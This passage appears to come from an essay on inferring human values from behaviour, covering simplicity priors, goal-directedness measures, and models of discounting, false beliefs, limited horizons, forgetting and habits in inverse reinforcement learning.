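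Kokotajlo thought that this begged the question, and his logic was right, because if a short calculation can derive the table from the shortest program for the behaviour, the table adds almost no complexity. Armstrong conceded that such a calculation might exist, but he considered the fact that nobody has found one to be evidence against it.

That evidence is modest, but there is a better reason to doubt that the sensible pair is the shortest program. Another commenter would have been astonished if people carried a reward in their heads and acted to maximise it. If they don't, the shortest program for the student's behaviour may well describe something like a developing brain and its surroundings, with no recognisable planner or reward. Kokotajlo expected something similar, and suspected that Occam's razor would be insufficient after all. People would still have to argue about which parts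 of the program the AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

The same commenter also explained why physics is an easier case. Prediction requires no decomposition, and someone who can predict every event has most of what they want from physics, whereas an AI needs more than perfect predictions of the student to help them. Counterfactual questions do require a decomposition, even in physics. If the only law is "E happens", then E would still have happened if somebody had posted the nuclear launch codes online. The commenter accepted that simplicity alone probably fails for such questions in physics too.

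Physicists also have more evidence. They can change the conditions in an experiment and watch the same laws operate, and another participant pointed out that the history of the universe contains countless examples of the laws turning one state into the next. A person's policy provides only one example of a planner applied to a reward function, and nobody can give the student different values to see what the same planner does with them.

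Proposition 8 holds up best in the exchange. Kokotajlo argued that every theory has a reversed twin whose changes cancel out, so an objection based on twins would make Occam's razor useless everywhere. But in physics the twins are usually harmless. If physicists swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" on every electric charge, all their predictions would stay the same and nobody would need to know which labelling was correct. An AI that swaps the sign of a person's reward, however, will work against them. The prior might favour the right sign by a few bits, but a language that makes "minimise cost" slightly easier to write than "maximise reward" could make it favour the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore don't need Conjecture 9, because the sensible pair has a dangerous twin that is almost equally simple, whether or not the pair itself is complex.

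Simplicity can still help once other assumptions are in place. Kokotajlo gave the example of someone who says they care about the poor but gives little, conspicuously and to ineffective causes. Supposing that the person mainly wants to look generous is much simpler than explaining away each of these facts, and quite possibly correct. Simplicity helps here because both explanations already assume that the person is reasonably good at getting what they want, so only the motive is left to determine.

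### Counting running time

Kolmogorov complexity depends on a program's length but not on how long it runs, which leads to strange results. Kokotajlo imagined a universe with simple laws whose inhabitants simulate ours and write out somebody's policy in giant flaming letters. "Run that universe until the letters appear, then read them" could be a very short but extremely slow program for the policy. A *speed prior* penalises slow programs as well as long ones, and Kokotajlo thought something like it might suit a finite mind better.

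Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in an appendix. One of their measures is

Kt(p, R) = length(p) + length(R) + log(running time)

where the lengths are those of the programs for the planner and the reward function, and the measure is the smallest total that any such programs achieve. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time costs one bit. The rule-follower escapes any penalty, because it never looks at its reward function and so runs about as fast as the policy itself.

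The greedy planner is slower because it checks every action, and R_π has to run the whole policy at each check. With four actions that takes about four times as long, which adds only 2 bits if the measure counts the logarithm of running time. A harsher measure adds the running time itself, and there the delay could add much more. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the delay with a planner that reads the program for the reward function, detects that it is a wrapper around a policy, and runs the policy once. This fix is somewhat contrived, and it works only if planners can read code. But the rule-follower doesn't need it, and one degenerate pair that scores as simple is enough to cause trouble.

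A speed prior could even lower the probability of the sensible pair. Planning ahead takes much more computation than reacting, so the prior may favor a description in which the student acts only on reflex.

Other proposed fixes also fail. Requiring a simple reward function still allows the rule-follower, whose reward is 0, and requiring a simple planner still allows the greedy one. Some people have suggested that the planner and reward should be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but we could still model the student as a rule-follower on weekdays and a greedy planner at weekends, and adjust the split until the complexities match. Armstrong told Kokotajlo that two bits of information are enough to rule out the three standard cases, but that others almost as bad would replace them.

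### Scoring a goal by how much it explains

Simplicity can also be used to ask whether a goal makes behaviour easier to describe. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculated the probability that a system is an agent pursuing a goal rather than a device that merely reacts. They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent heads for one of the balloons and sometimes slips, while a device follows rules such as "turn when facing a wall". When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured the agent explanation by about 900 to 1. They still favoured it when the triangle took 66 steps over a route that needed only 36. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds overwhelmingly favoured the device explanation.

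These verdicts are sensible, but Orseau and colleagues had supplied the four candidate goals, which did not include "do whatever the triangle does". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that they tested the method only on small grids. They also faced a problem with running time, because if a speed prior penalises devices for computation but does not penalise agents for planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggested compensating by doubling the penalty on the goal's length. The behaviour does not determine the size of that penalty, and a different size would give different verdicts.

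Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician working on AI alignment, has a more ambitious proposal in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. For a given policy, consider every possible goal together with every possible set of starting beliefs, and give each combination the score

complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well − complexity of the goal and beliefs

The highest score that any goal gets measures how agentic the policy is, and the goal with that score is the natural candidate for what the agent wants. For example, suppose that stating the goal of winning at chess, along with suitable beliefs, takes 1,000 bits, and that the simplest policy that wins as often as a certain player takes 50,000. Winning then scores 49,000. "Do exactly what this player does" scores about 0, because the goal is as long as the policy. Losing scores below 0, because a policy of always resigning at once loses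 at least as often as this player and takes hardly any bits to describe.

This rules out the greedy pair, the rule-follower and the sign flip. Kosoy offered one version of the idea as a challenge to Armstrong's thesis that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, but the two conflict less than they appear to. Kosoy's score applies only to agents that pursue their goals well given their beliefs, which excludes the anti-optimiser from the start. That restriction is a precise version of the principle of charity, and much the kind of small normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann asked for.

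The proposal has unsolved problems even if one accepts its assumptions. Kosoy conjectured that a perfect agent's goal would be essentially unique. Comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* showed that this is false as stated, because the agent's policy remains optimal when one changes the value of everything that follows an action it never takes. Another commenter pointed out that a very short program can search through plans for an extremely long time, so a superb agent may get a low score. Kosoy agreed, and regards this version as a toy model that should be replaced by a measure that counts computation time.

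Applying it to people is harder still. Kosoy expects the inferred goal to become exact only as the score grows without limit, and at that limit the person already acts optimally and needs no help. The student is far below that limit, where errors in the inferred goal might cancel out whatever the AI gains by planning better. The score allows for mistaken beliefs, so it can fit both explanations of the missed deadline. Each takes only a few extra bits, and the choice between them could depend on which is shorter in an arbitrarily chosen programming language.

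Related measures leave a similar gap. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* compares the complexity of an agent's behaviour with that of the simplest goal it already optimises. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores behaviour against either a known goal or a class of goals that somebody has to choose. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents can be told from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle.

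Other recent theoretical work states its assumption about the planner explicitly. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study someone who acts badly at first and improves with experience in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They assume either that the person's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, or that their choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern. For each assumption, they prove guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward or show that no guarantee is possible. Neither assumption holds if the student really wants to finish on time but keeps allowing two weeks for every paper.

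## Which models of limited planning and mistaken belief have been tried?

The student who misses the deadline might have a false belief, a short planning horizon or a weakness for whatever is close at hand. Researchers have built planners for all of these. Most start from the Bellman equation, which gives the value V of a situation s to someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

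The sum runs over the situations s′ that might come next. A situation's value is the reward the best action brings now plus the discounted value of the situation that follows, averaged over the possible outcomes. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) produced a catalogue of biases by altering one piece of this equation at a time. Softening the max gives Boltzmann rationality. Distorting P gives a person with false beliefs about what will happen, distorting R gives one who overweights losses, and changing γ gives one who is impatient. Every change adds at least one number that the AI has to assume or estimate.

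### Temptation and discounting

Under the usual exponential discounting, a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value. *Hyperbolic discounting* replaces γ^t with 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1 and time in days, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that people show such reversals in experiments, and that exponential discounting is the only kind that rules them out.

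What someone does depends on whether they foresee the reversal, as well as on the curve. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates this with a walk to lunch. Alice lives near a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut chain. She takes the shortest path to the café, which runs past the farther branch, and turns into the doughnut shop just before she reaches the café. This route is odd whichever she wanted, because someone after a doughnut would have gone to the nearer branch and someone after the café would have kept walking.

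For example, suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice, a meal at the café is worth 10, and k = 1 per step.

| Where Alice could eat | Steps from the start | Value seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 8 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Farther doughnut shop | 9 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Café, by the direct path | 11 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| Café, by a detour that avoids both doughnut shops | 13 | 10/14 = 0.71 |

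At the start, the café looks best to Alice, so she takes the direct path. When she is one step from the farther doughnut shop and three steps from the café, the doughnut is worth 6/2 = 3 to her and the café 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes in for the doughnut. Alice is a *naive* planner, who doesn't expect her preferences to change on the way.

Beth has the same tastes but is a *sophisticated* planner. She knows that on the direct path she would give in and end up at the farther doughnut shop, so she values that path at only 0.60 and takes the detour to the café.

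Evans and colleagues write the value of an action a, judged from d steps beforehand, as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

where U is the reward function under its economic name, utility. Naive and sophisticated planners differ only in how they predict the next action a′. The naive planner assumes that her future self will still judge from today's distance, d + 1. The sophisticated planner sets the distance back to 0, which is how her future self will really judge. Both then choose by the Boltzmann rule.

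Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* planner, who sticks to the original plan despite temptation. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before joining, but the rest of it is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 after joining. A resolute person joins and exercises, a naive one joins and goes home, and a sophisticated one never joins. An AI that leaves out discounting would conclude that the person who never joins doesn't want to be fit.

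### Working back from the walk

To infer preferences from walks like these, Evans and colleagues described an agent by its utilities, its beliefs about which places are open, its impatience k, its level of random noise, and its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated). They then applied Bayes's rule to all of these at once:

P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) × P(agent)

They gave every value within set limits the same prior probability, wrote each planner as a short program, and had software score every combination on a grid of values. From Alice's walk alone, they inferred that either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive discounter. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than a doughnut, or she wouldn't have set off for it, but not so much more that she could resist the doughnut. With the numbers above and no noise, the café must be worth between 8 and 12.

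Beth's detour past the noodle shop has another explanation if the shop was closed. She may have wanted noodles, found it shut and settled for the café. The program gave this explanation more weight when it also assumed that Beth liked noodles and had firmly believed the shop was open.

The most telling test used three lunches, at which the same agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. Counting choices favours doughnuts, but the program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. That probability rose when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of heavy noise. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café lunch as a random slip.

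Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. For example, some thought the walker hadn't known the nearer doughnut shop was open. The program's three highest-scoring explanations matched theirs. Of 50 people shown the three lunches, 54% said the agent preferred the café.

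The margin of error on that 54% was 7 points, so an even split fits the data, and the share of people who give an answer isn't the same thing as a program's confidence in it. The written explanations are better evidence, because people volunteered the same kinds of mistake that the program could represent. But agreement between the program and human judges doesn't show that either is right about what somebody wants, and Evans and colleagues listed finding another standard as a priority. Their model also assumes that Alice's undiscounted utilities are what she really wants. This is a normative assumption, and her walk is consistent with the view that the doughnut was her real preference.

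Even with a correct model of someone's impatience, an AI may not be able to fully learn their values from their behaviour. Suppose an AI knows that a person's k is exactly 1, so that they count the next step at half value. Now add 5 to the reward for starting a two-step plan and subtract 10 from everything that can follow. The person behaves exactly as before, because half of 10 cancels the 5. But if the AI corrects for impatience by weighing both steps equally, it will value the plan 5 lower. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment that is sure to end after a limited number of steps. Whenever the AI discounts the next step differently from the person, some reward function fits all the person's behaviour but leads the AI to recommend a different policy. The proof covers behaviour in a single environment, so watching people in several might reduce the ambiguity.

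### False beliefs about how the world works

Believing that a closed shop is open is a mistake about the current state of the world. The student's mistake is about dynamics, meaning what actions lead to, because they overestimate how much a day of writing will produce. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, modelled such a person as planning well in an imaginary world:

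Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from the person's own model of the world

The person then chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with Q as the value of each action. This adds a whole internal model of what follows each action, rather than a single number. An AI that leaves out this model assumes that people foresee the results of their actions, so it interprets a missed deadline as something the student was willing to accept.

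Inferring the goal and the internal model together brings back the ambiguity between values and mistakes. Reddy and colleagues therefore first estimated the internal model by watching people do tasks with known goals, then used that model to infer unknown goals. One known task isn't enough, because any behaviour fits a person who believes that every action leads straight to the target. Adding tasks with other targets makes that explanation much less plausible. For the student, one might offer a large payment for finishing an essay by a fixed date, infer from when they start how fast they believe they write, and use that belief to reinterpret the missed deadline.

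In simulation, standard IRL failed to recover the rewards of users with badly wrong internal models, but it succeeded when given an internal model learned from known tasks. Estimating the rewards and the internal model together did better than chance but much worse than learning the internal model first.

Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The internal model that best fitted their play had a slower game speed than the real game. An assistant used this model to work out where each player expected a keypress to take the craft, and chose the action that would actually take it there. With the assistant, players crashed less and landed more often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended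 actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The assistance did help players, but a false belief about the game isn't the only explanation for how they played. A player who understands gravity perfectly but reacts slowly might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may also know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the true one takes too much computation. The difference hardly matters for landing a spacecraft, but it would matter to an assistant choosing between telling the student how long papers take and helping them to plan.

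Chan and colleagues represented some false beliefs with a single number, ω. In their model of optimism, a person multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If ω = 1, an even chance of outcomes worth 0 and 1 looks like a 73% chance of the better one. A negative ω makes the person a pessimist. If an AI ignores an optimist's ω, it will treat a mistaken gamble as evidence that the person values the prize more than they do.

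### Short horizons and fear of losses

A person with a planning horizon of h steps considers only the rewards within those steps. An AI that assumes people have unlimited foresight would have to explain why a student who cared about a deadline ignored it for nearly a month.

Chan and colleagues describe a grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one farther away. A short-sighted person goes for the small reward because the large one lies beyond their planning horizon. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the person values the two rewards nearly equally. Limited horizons can also predict real choices well. Kim and colleagues report that in the Google Maps work on routes, a ten-step horizon predicted people's choices at least as well as an infinite one.

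Attitudes to risk change the reward term. Chan and colleagues used a formula inspired by prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses:

f(r) = log(1 + r) for a gain, and −c × log(1 + |r|) for a loss

The added parameter c sets how much more losses count than gains. A coin toss that wins 20 or loses 10 has an average gain of 5. But with natural logarithms and c = 2, the two outcomes feel like +3.0 and −4.8, so the person refuses the toss. An AI that leaves out f would conclude that winning 20 matters less to this person than losing 10.

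This bias is especially hard to separate from a value because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a person who plans with f(R) always makes the same choices as one who plans perfectly and has f(R) as their reward function. Yet an assistant should turn down the bet for this person if losses really do hurt them twice as much, and should perhaps accept it if they merely overestimate how much the loss will hurt.

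### The price of paying attention

People also make poor choices because they don't look. Under *rational inattention*, a person decides how much to find out by maximising

expected reward − λ × information gathered

where information means the reduction in their uncertainty about the situation, and λ is the price of attention. The best way to choose is then

P(a | s) ∝ P(a) × exp(R(s, a)/λ)

Here P(a) is how often the person picks option a across all situations. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ and an added bias towards options that usually turn out well. It also avoids the problem with the second slice of cake, because two identical slices count as one option.

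Without λ, an AI would assume that a shopper who never compares phone tariffs doesn't mind paying more. Showing the prices side by side could test this. It should change the shopper's choices if comparing tariffs was too much trouble, but not if the shopper doesn't mind paying more.

Rawat and Rust describe a 2020 model that brought rational inattention into IRL. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, asks the prior question of how to tell from an agent's decisions whether it is maximising any utility at all while also choosing what to observe. The method is intended for radars that adapt to what they detect, but it comes from consumer economics. In its simplest form, without attention costs, it checks the decisions for contradictions. Someone who buys basket A when B is cheaper, and B when A is cheaper, is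 not maximising a fixed utility in which more is always better. If there are no contradictions, the method returns a set of utility functions that fit the decisions, rather than a single best guess.

### Searching, acting and searching again

A strict horizon has an awkward consequence. If the only thing a person wants is ten steps away and they can see three, every action looks equally good and they have no reason to move. Real people head for somewhere promising and think again when they get there. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, turned this into a planner:

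1. Draw a random search budget, the number of situations the person will consider before giving up.
2. Search for a plan within the budget, usually exploring first the situations where steps taken so far plus estimated steps to the goal come to the least.
3. Follow the partial plan to the most recent situation chosen in the search.
4. When the plan runs out, or something unexpected happens, draw a new budget and search again.

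Two parameters set how persistent the person is, and another sets how random the search is. The modeller must also supply the rule for estimating the distance to the goal.

The inference algorithm, *sequential inverse plan search*, keeps several guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As the person moves, it extends only the plans that have run out, and gives more weight to guesses that predicted the move. From time to time it drops poor guesses and tries new ones. It never has to solve the whole problem for every possible goal, as standard Bayesian IRL must before it can start.

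Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues tested the goal-inference algorithm on mazes with locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems. In one maze, the player uses a key to get closer to the blue gem without realising that reaching it will take two more keys. The plan can no longer succeed, but the algorithm still identifies the blue gem as the goal. Boltzmann models do badly when a player makes a different kind of mistake, forgetting a key and turning back for it. They treat the retreat as quite likely to be random noise, although it is a strong clue to the player's goal. Across ten recorded attempts, the algorithm's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average guesses of eight people, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann model.

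The gain in accuracy is less clear. Three quarters of the way through the maze recordings, the algorithm ranked the right gem first 74% of the time. Standard Bayesian IRL did so 33% of the time, no better than chance, but mainly because its calculations hadn't converged. A version of it that saw the recordings in advance, and so knew which situations to concentrate on, reached 80%. The new planner's advantage therefore came partly from making the computation feasible. The algorithm also worked with real players, picking the right one of three gems 79% of the time in a test with five people. All these tests gave the algorithm a short list of possible goals, and nobody can write such a list for a person's life.

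### Why a known bias can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that a bias in a person's planning can make their values easier to infer, provided that the AI knows the bias. Perfect planners often do the same thing whatever they value, which gives an observer no evidence about their values, but a bias can make people with different values act differently.

The clearest example is a simulated driver who wants to move into the right-hand lane between two slower cars. The driver cares about keeping up speed to one of four degrees, and the AI tries to infer which. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared a lot. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead gave the AI about one bit of information, enough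 to cut four equally likely possibilities to two, while watching one who planned seven steps ahead gave it almost none.

Freedman and colleagues' unreliable judges are informative for the same reason. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases where a perfect planner's policy reveals nothing about the reward, the policy of a Boltzmann planner with a known β reveals it exactly.

Chan and colleagues also ran the comparison on 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. With enough data, every kind of bias except loss aversion had some setting that revealed more about the reward function than perfect planning did, and optimism revealed the most. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

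All of this evidence comes from simulated people. To measure how well an AI infers somebody's rewards, an experimenter must already know the true rewards, and finding those for a real person requires solving the same problem. The result also depends on the AI having a precise model of the bias, since a wrong model can leave it with a worse estimate of the rewards than if it had never watched the person. Still, the result establishes that an AI can learn a biased person's rewards, because predictable mistakes provide information about them. The difficulty is finding out which mistakes a person makes.

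### Limited memory

Until recently, most of these planners had perfect memories. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who forget some things but plan sensibly with what they remember. Its example is a person who forgets where they left their phone and searches places that seem irrelevant to anyone who saw where they put it.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a user who starts in a corridor, can look at an object in a room at one end, and must then walk to whichever of two exits has the matching object. At each step, every memory of the object has a probability θ of disappearing. If θ = 0.4, the memory of a single glimpse has less than an 8% chance of lasting five steps. They used reinforcement learning to find the best policy for each of 11 values of θ. With perfect memory, the user glances at the object and goes straight to the right exit. At 0.4, the user stays to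 look several times. At 0.7, the user forgets on the way and goes back to check, and at 1, the user guesses without looking. An observer who doesn't account for forgetting might think the user who goes back likes the room.

The AI starts with every value of θ equally likely and updates after each move, tracking what a user with each value would probably still remember. Its average error had fallen by 90% by step 45 and was 0.009, on a scale from 0 to 1, after 100 steps. Nearby values can be hard to distinguish at first because users with, for example, θ at 0.4 and 0.6 often act alike. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by choosing environments in which behaviour should reveal the most about a person's cognitive limits.

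Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that could remind users of what they had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell them what to do. It mostly left users alone when θ was 0.3 or less, gave more reminders and advice to moderately forgetful ones, and relied more on direct instructions when θ was 0.9 or more, since those users would forget a reminder at once. The student needs this kind of help, matched to the reason for the mistake. But the users were simulated, and the assistant knew from the start what they wanted and what form their forgetting took, so it had to learn only one number.

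### Foresight that changes with the situation

A fixed horizon is also unrealistic, because the same person may look far ahead on an empty street and only a moment ahead in traffic. Kim and colleagues built varying horizons into IRL, using data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Their system learns one reward function and several policies. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. The horizons were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for pedestrians, and between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds for drivers. A separate network, the router, weights the policies according to the current situation.

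On held-out episodes, the action the system predicted as most likely matched what pedestrians did 64.7% of the time, against 54.9% for a standard method without a limited horizon. For drivers, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Part of the gain came from letting foresight vary within an episode. When Kim and colleagues kept the mix of depths fixed for each episode, accuracy fell to 61.7% for pedestrians and 67.5% for drivers. Near other vehicles, the router gave more weight to short foresight for pedestrians and to long foresight for drivers.

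In these tasks, the new system's more realistic planner mostly improved the prediction of actions. The rewards it inferred were fairly similar to the standard method's, with a correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Two runs of the same method that differed only in their random starting points agreed only slightly better for pedestrians and about equally well for drivers.

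Kim and colleagues found weak outside evidence that the inferred depths measure something real. Pedestrians whose foresight varied less reported more anxiety (correlation −0.30), but this was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how well they did at the task. More impulsive drivers changed their foresight more when close to the car ahead (correlation 0.42 after the same adjustment), but the measure of that change was poorly reproducible across training runs. A direct test would be to put people under time pressure and see whether the inferred depth falls.

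Plain imitation, which infers no reward, still predicted people best, at 68.9% for pedestrians and 79.4% for drivers. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision did as well as imitation. Much of that driving may therefore involve little planning.

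## How can habits and rules of thumb be told apart from values?

A driver who brakes whenever the car ahead gets close may not be weighing any options at that moment. It is harder for an AI to learn people's values from such automatic behaviour than from noisy or short-sighted choices. A noisy chooser still picks better options more often, and a short-sighted one picks the best option within reach, so both change their behaviour when an option gets better or worse. Someone acting from habit, like the student opening their email, may carry on after the result has lost its value, so the repetition is weak evidence that they want the result.

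The problem can start even earlier, when the AI decides what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, imagine a video of two pilots in which someone attacks one of them and he hits back by reflex. Labeling the punch as an action like any other assumes that reflexes reveal values. IRL can't correct that assumption from the data, which don't include the mental process behind the punch.

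### Stored values and plans

Psychologists distinguish two ways of controlling behaviour. Under *model-based* control, a person knows what each action leads to and works out which one is best now. Under *model-free* control, they keep only a running estimate of how well each action has paid off, which a simple rule can update after each experience:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward received − old estimate)

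The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. Suppose the coffee from a vending machine has been worth 10 to someone for years, and a colleague warns them that it is now undrinkable, so its value is 0. Under model-based control, they stop buying it at once. Under model-free control with α = 0.1, their estimate of its value stays at 10 until they drink a cup, and then falls only to 9.

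According to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016), habits rely on stored estimates of how rewarding actions are. Using these estimates takes less computation than planning but adapts more slowly to change. On one account, people plan at first and rely more on stored estimates as these become accurate. A habit is therefore some evidence of what used to reward the person, and in a stable environment the person may still want it.

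### Spoiling the reward

The standard test for a habit is *outcome devaluation*, in which experimenters make an outcome less desirable and check whether the behaviour that produced it changes. In an experiment that Gershman and colleagues describe, Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, then paired the food with illness while the lever was absent. When the lever returned, moderately trained rats stopped pressing it, but extensively trained rats carried on. Experimenters give no food in this last stage, so the rats can't learn from new experience that pressing has become a bad idea.

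This has worked badly in people, though it looks like what an AI needs because it separates wanting from repeating by behaviour alone. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people with three days of practice kept pressing keys for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people with one day of practice cut back. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five attempts to produce habits through extra practice, including two using Tricomi's task, and all five failed. In one, participants pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks, and those with 99 practice trials were no more likely than those with 6 to keep pressing after the experimenters had disconnected the electrode. In another, the three-day group averaged 11,407 key presses in practice and the one-day group 2,105, yet both cut back about equally on pressing for the snack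 they had just eaten.

Two more replications also found no effect of extra practice. Most of their participants hardly changed their behaviour even after brief training, and the researchers concluded that the task creates habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They ran the task with money and, after training, told 107 people that collecting gold would now cost them. About two-thirds clearly adjusted, including 77% of those with three days of practice and 56% of those with one. The better the devaluation had worked, judged by how unpleasant people rated the gold, the more they tended to change their pressing (a correlation of 0.32). Data from the two earlier replications showed similar correlations of 0.20 and 0.28.

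These correlations are modest and come from exploratory analyses, so they don't show that every apparent habit was really a want. But they reveal a serious problem for an AI using the test. Persisting is a sign of habit only if the person no longer values the result, and the AI was trying to find out what the person values.

De Wit and colleagues point out that even when the devaluation works, someone may persist because of a strong habit or poor planning. Fitting the learning rule for stored estimates doesn't distinguish the two. In two studies they discuss, measures of model-based learning predicted how well people adjusted to devaluation, but measures of model-free learning did not. An AI that fits the rule to someone's choices may therefore not have measured their habits at all. The other standard test reverses the link between action and reward, so that pressing the key prevents the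 reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues report that it doesn't detect newly trained habits in people either (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, 2025).

### Time pressure and familiar places

Habits are easier to see when people have to respond quickly. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned which of four keys to press for each of four images. One group practised 4,000 times over four days, and another about 40 times. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two images. The well-practised group pressed the old keys more often when they had to answer quickly, but not when they had more than 600 milliseconds to answer.

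Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups of just under 30 people the same six days of training, then tested one by swapping responses and the other by devaluing a result. In the swapping test, people gave old responses 28 percentage points less often when they had the most time to prepare than when they had the least. In the devaluation test, responses to the worthless result did not fall as people got more time. They did fall after the researchers corrected for how readily people responded at all, but much less than in the swapping test. Some of the apparent habits in the devaluation test may also have been forgetting. Average scores on a quiz about which image led to which result dropped from 93% to 79% over the training, and people who scored lower tended to distinguish less between valuable and worthless results.

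An AI could therefore give less weight to a choice that someone makes in a rush and reverses when they have more time. This would miss habits that people have time to override but don't. Location can also help identify habits. De Wit and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. They also cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, and up to 254 for some people. A few days of laboratory training may be too short to produce the habits that matter in daily life.

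### How people recognise a habit

People can spot habits without running any of these tests. Gershman and colleagues told participants about a man starting a new job. A colleague warns him that his office door jams if he turns the knob counter-clockwise, but he turns it that way anyway and traps a co-worker inside for the day. When participants knew that his doorknobs at home turned counter-clockwise, 32 of 41 explained the mistake as habit and only one thought he wanted to trap the co-worker. When his knobs at home turned clockwise, 27 of 41 called it an accident. An AI with no concept of habit or accident would have to treat the trapping as evidence of what he wanted.

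How quickly the man acted also influenced participants' judgements. If his knobs at home turned counter-clockwise, they expected him to get the office door wrong when he acted at once, but to get it right when he hesitated first. An AI could observe both learning history and hesitation, although most systems won't have a history detailed enough to include how someone's doorknobs turn.

But human judgement is an imperfect guide. In another experiment, participants watched a commuter take the same route eight times before a shortcut opened, and 86% predicted that the commuter would use it. Gershman and colleagues contrast this with a study of people navigating a virtual maze, in which most participants overlooked half of the shortcuts after nine repetitions. People seem to underestimate habit in others, so an AI that copies their judgements will tend to underestimate it too.

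### Bob the smoker

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the health effects, or think that he would relapse whatever he did. An AI that assumed Bob values smoking would correctly predict that he would refuse the treatment, and would predict his behavior accurately in many other imaginary situations. Yet most people would not want an assistant to offer Bob cigarettes at random moments. They conclude that standard IRL would not find Bob's true values even with data from endless random scenarios.

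Outcome devaluation might not help either. A smoker who crosses town at midnight to buy cigarettes is planning, and would probably stop buying a brand that turned out to contain no nicotine, so the test would class the smoking as goal-directed. But Bob may be planning with some skill to satisfy an addiction.

The example assumes that Bob doesn't value smoking. Some smokers enjoy it, know the risks and would rather not stop. An assistant would need to treat such a smoker differently from Bob, even though the two might buy the same cigarettes. According to Steinhardt and Evans, people tell such cases apart by drawing on their experience of addiction, which is hard to write down as a formal assumption.

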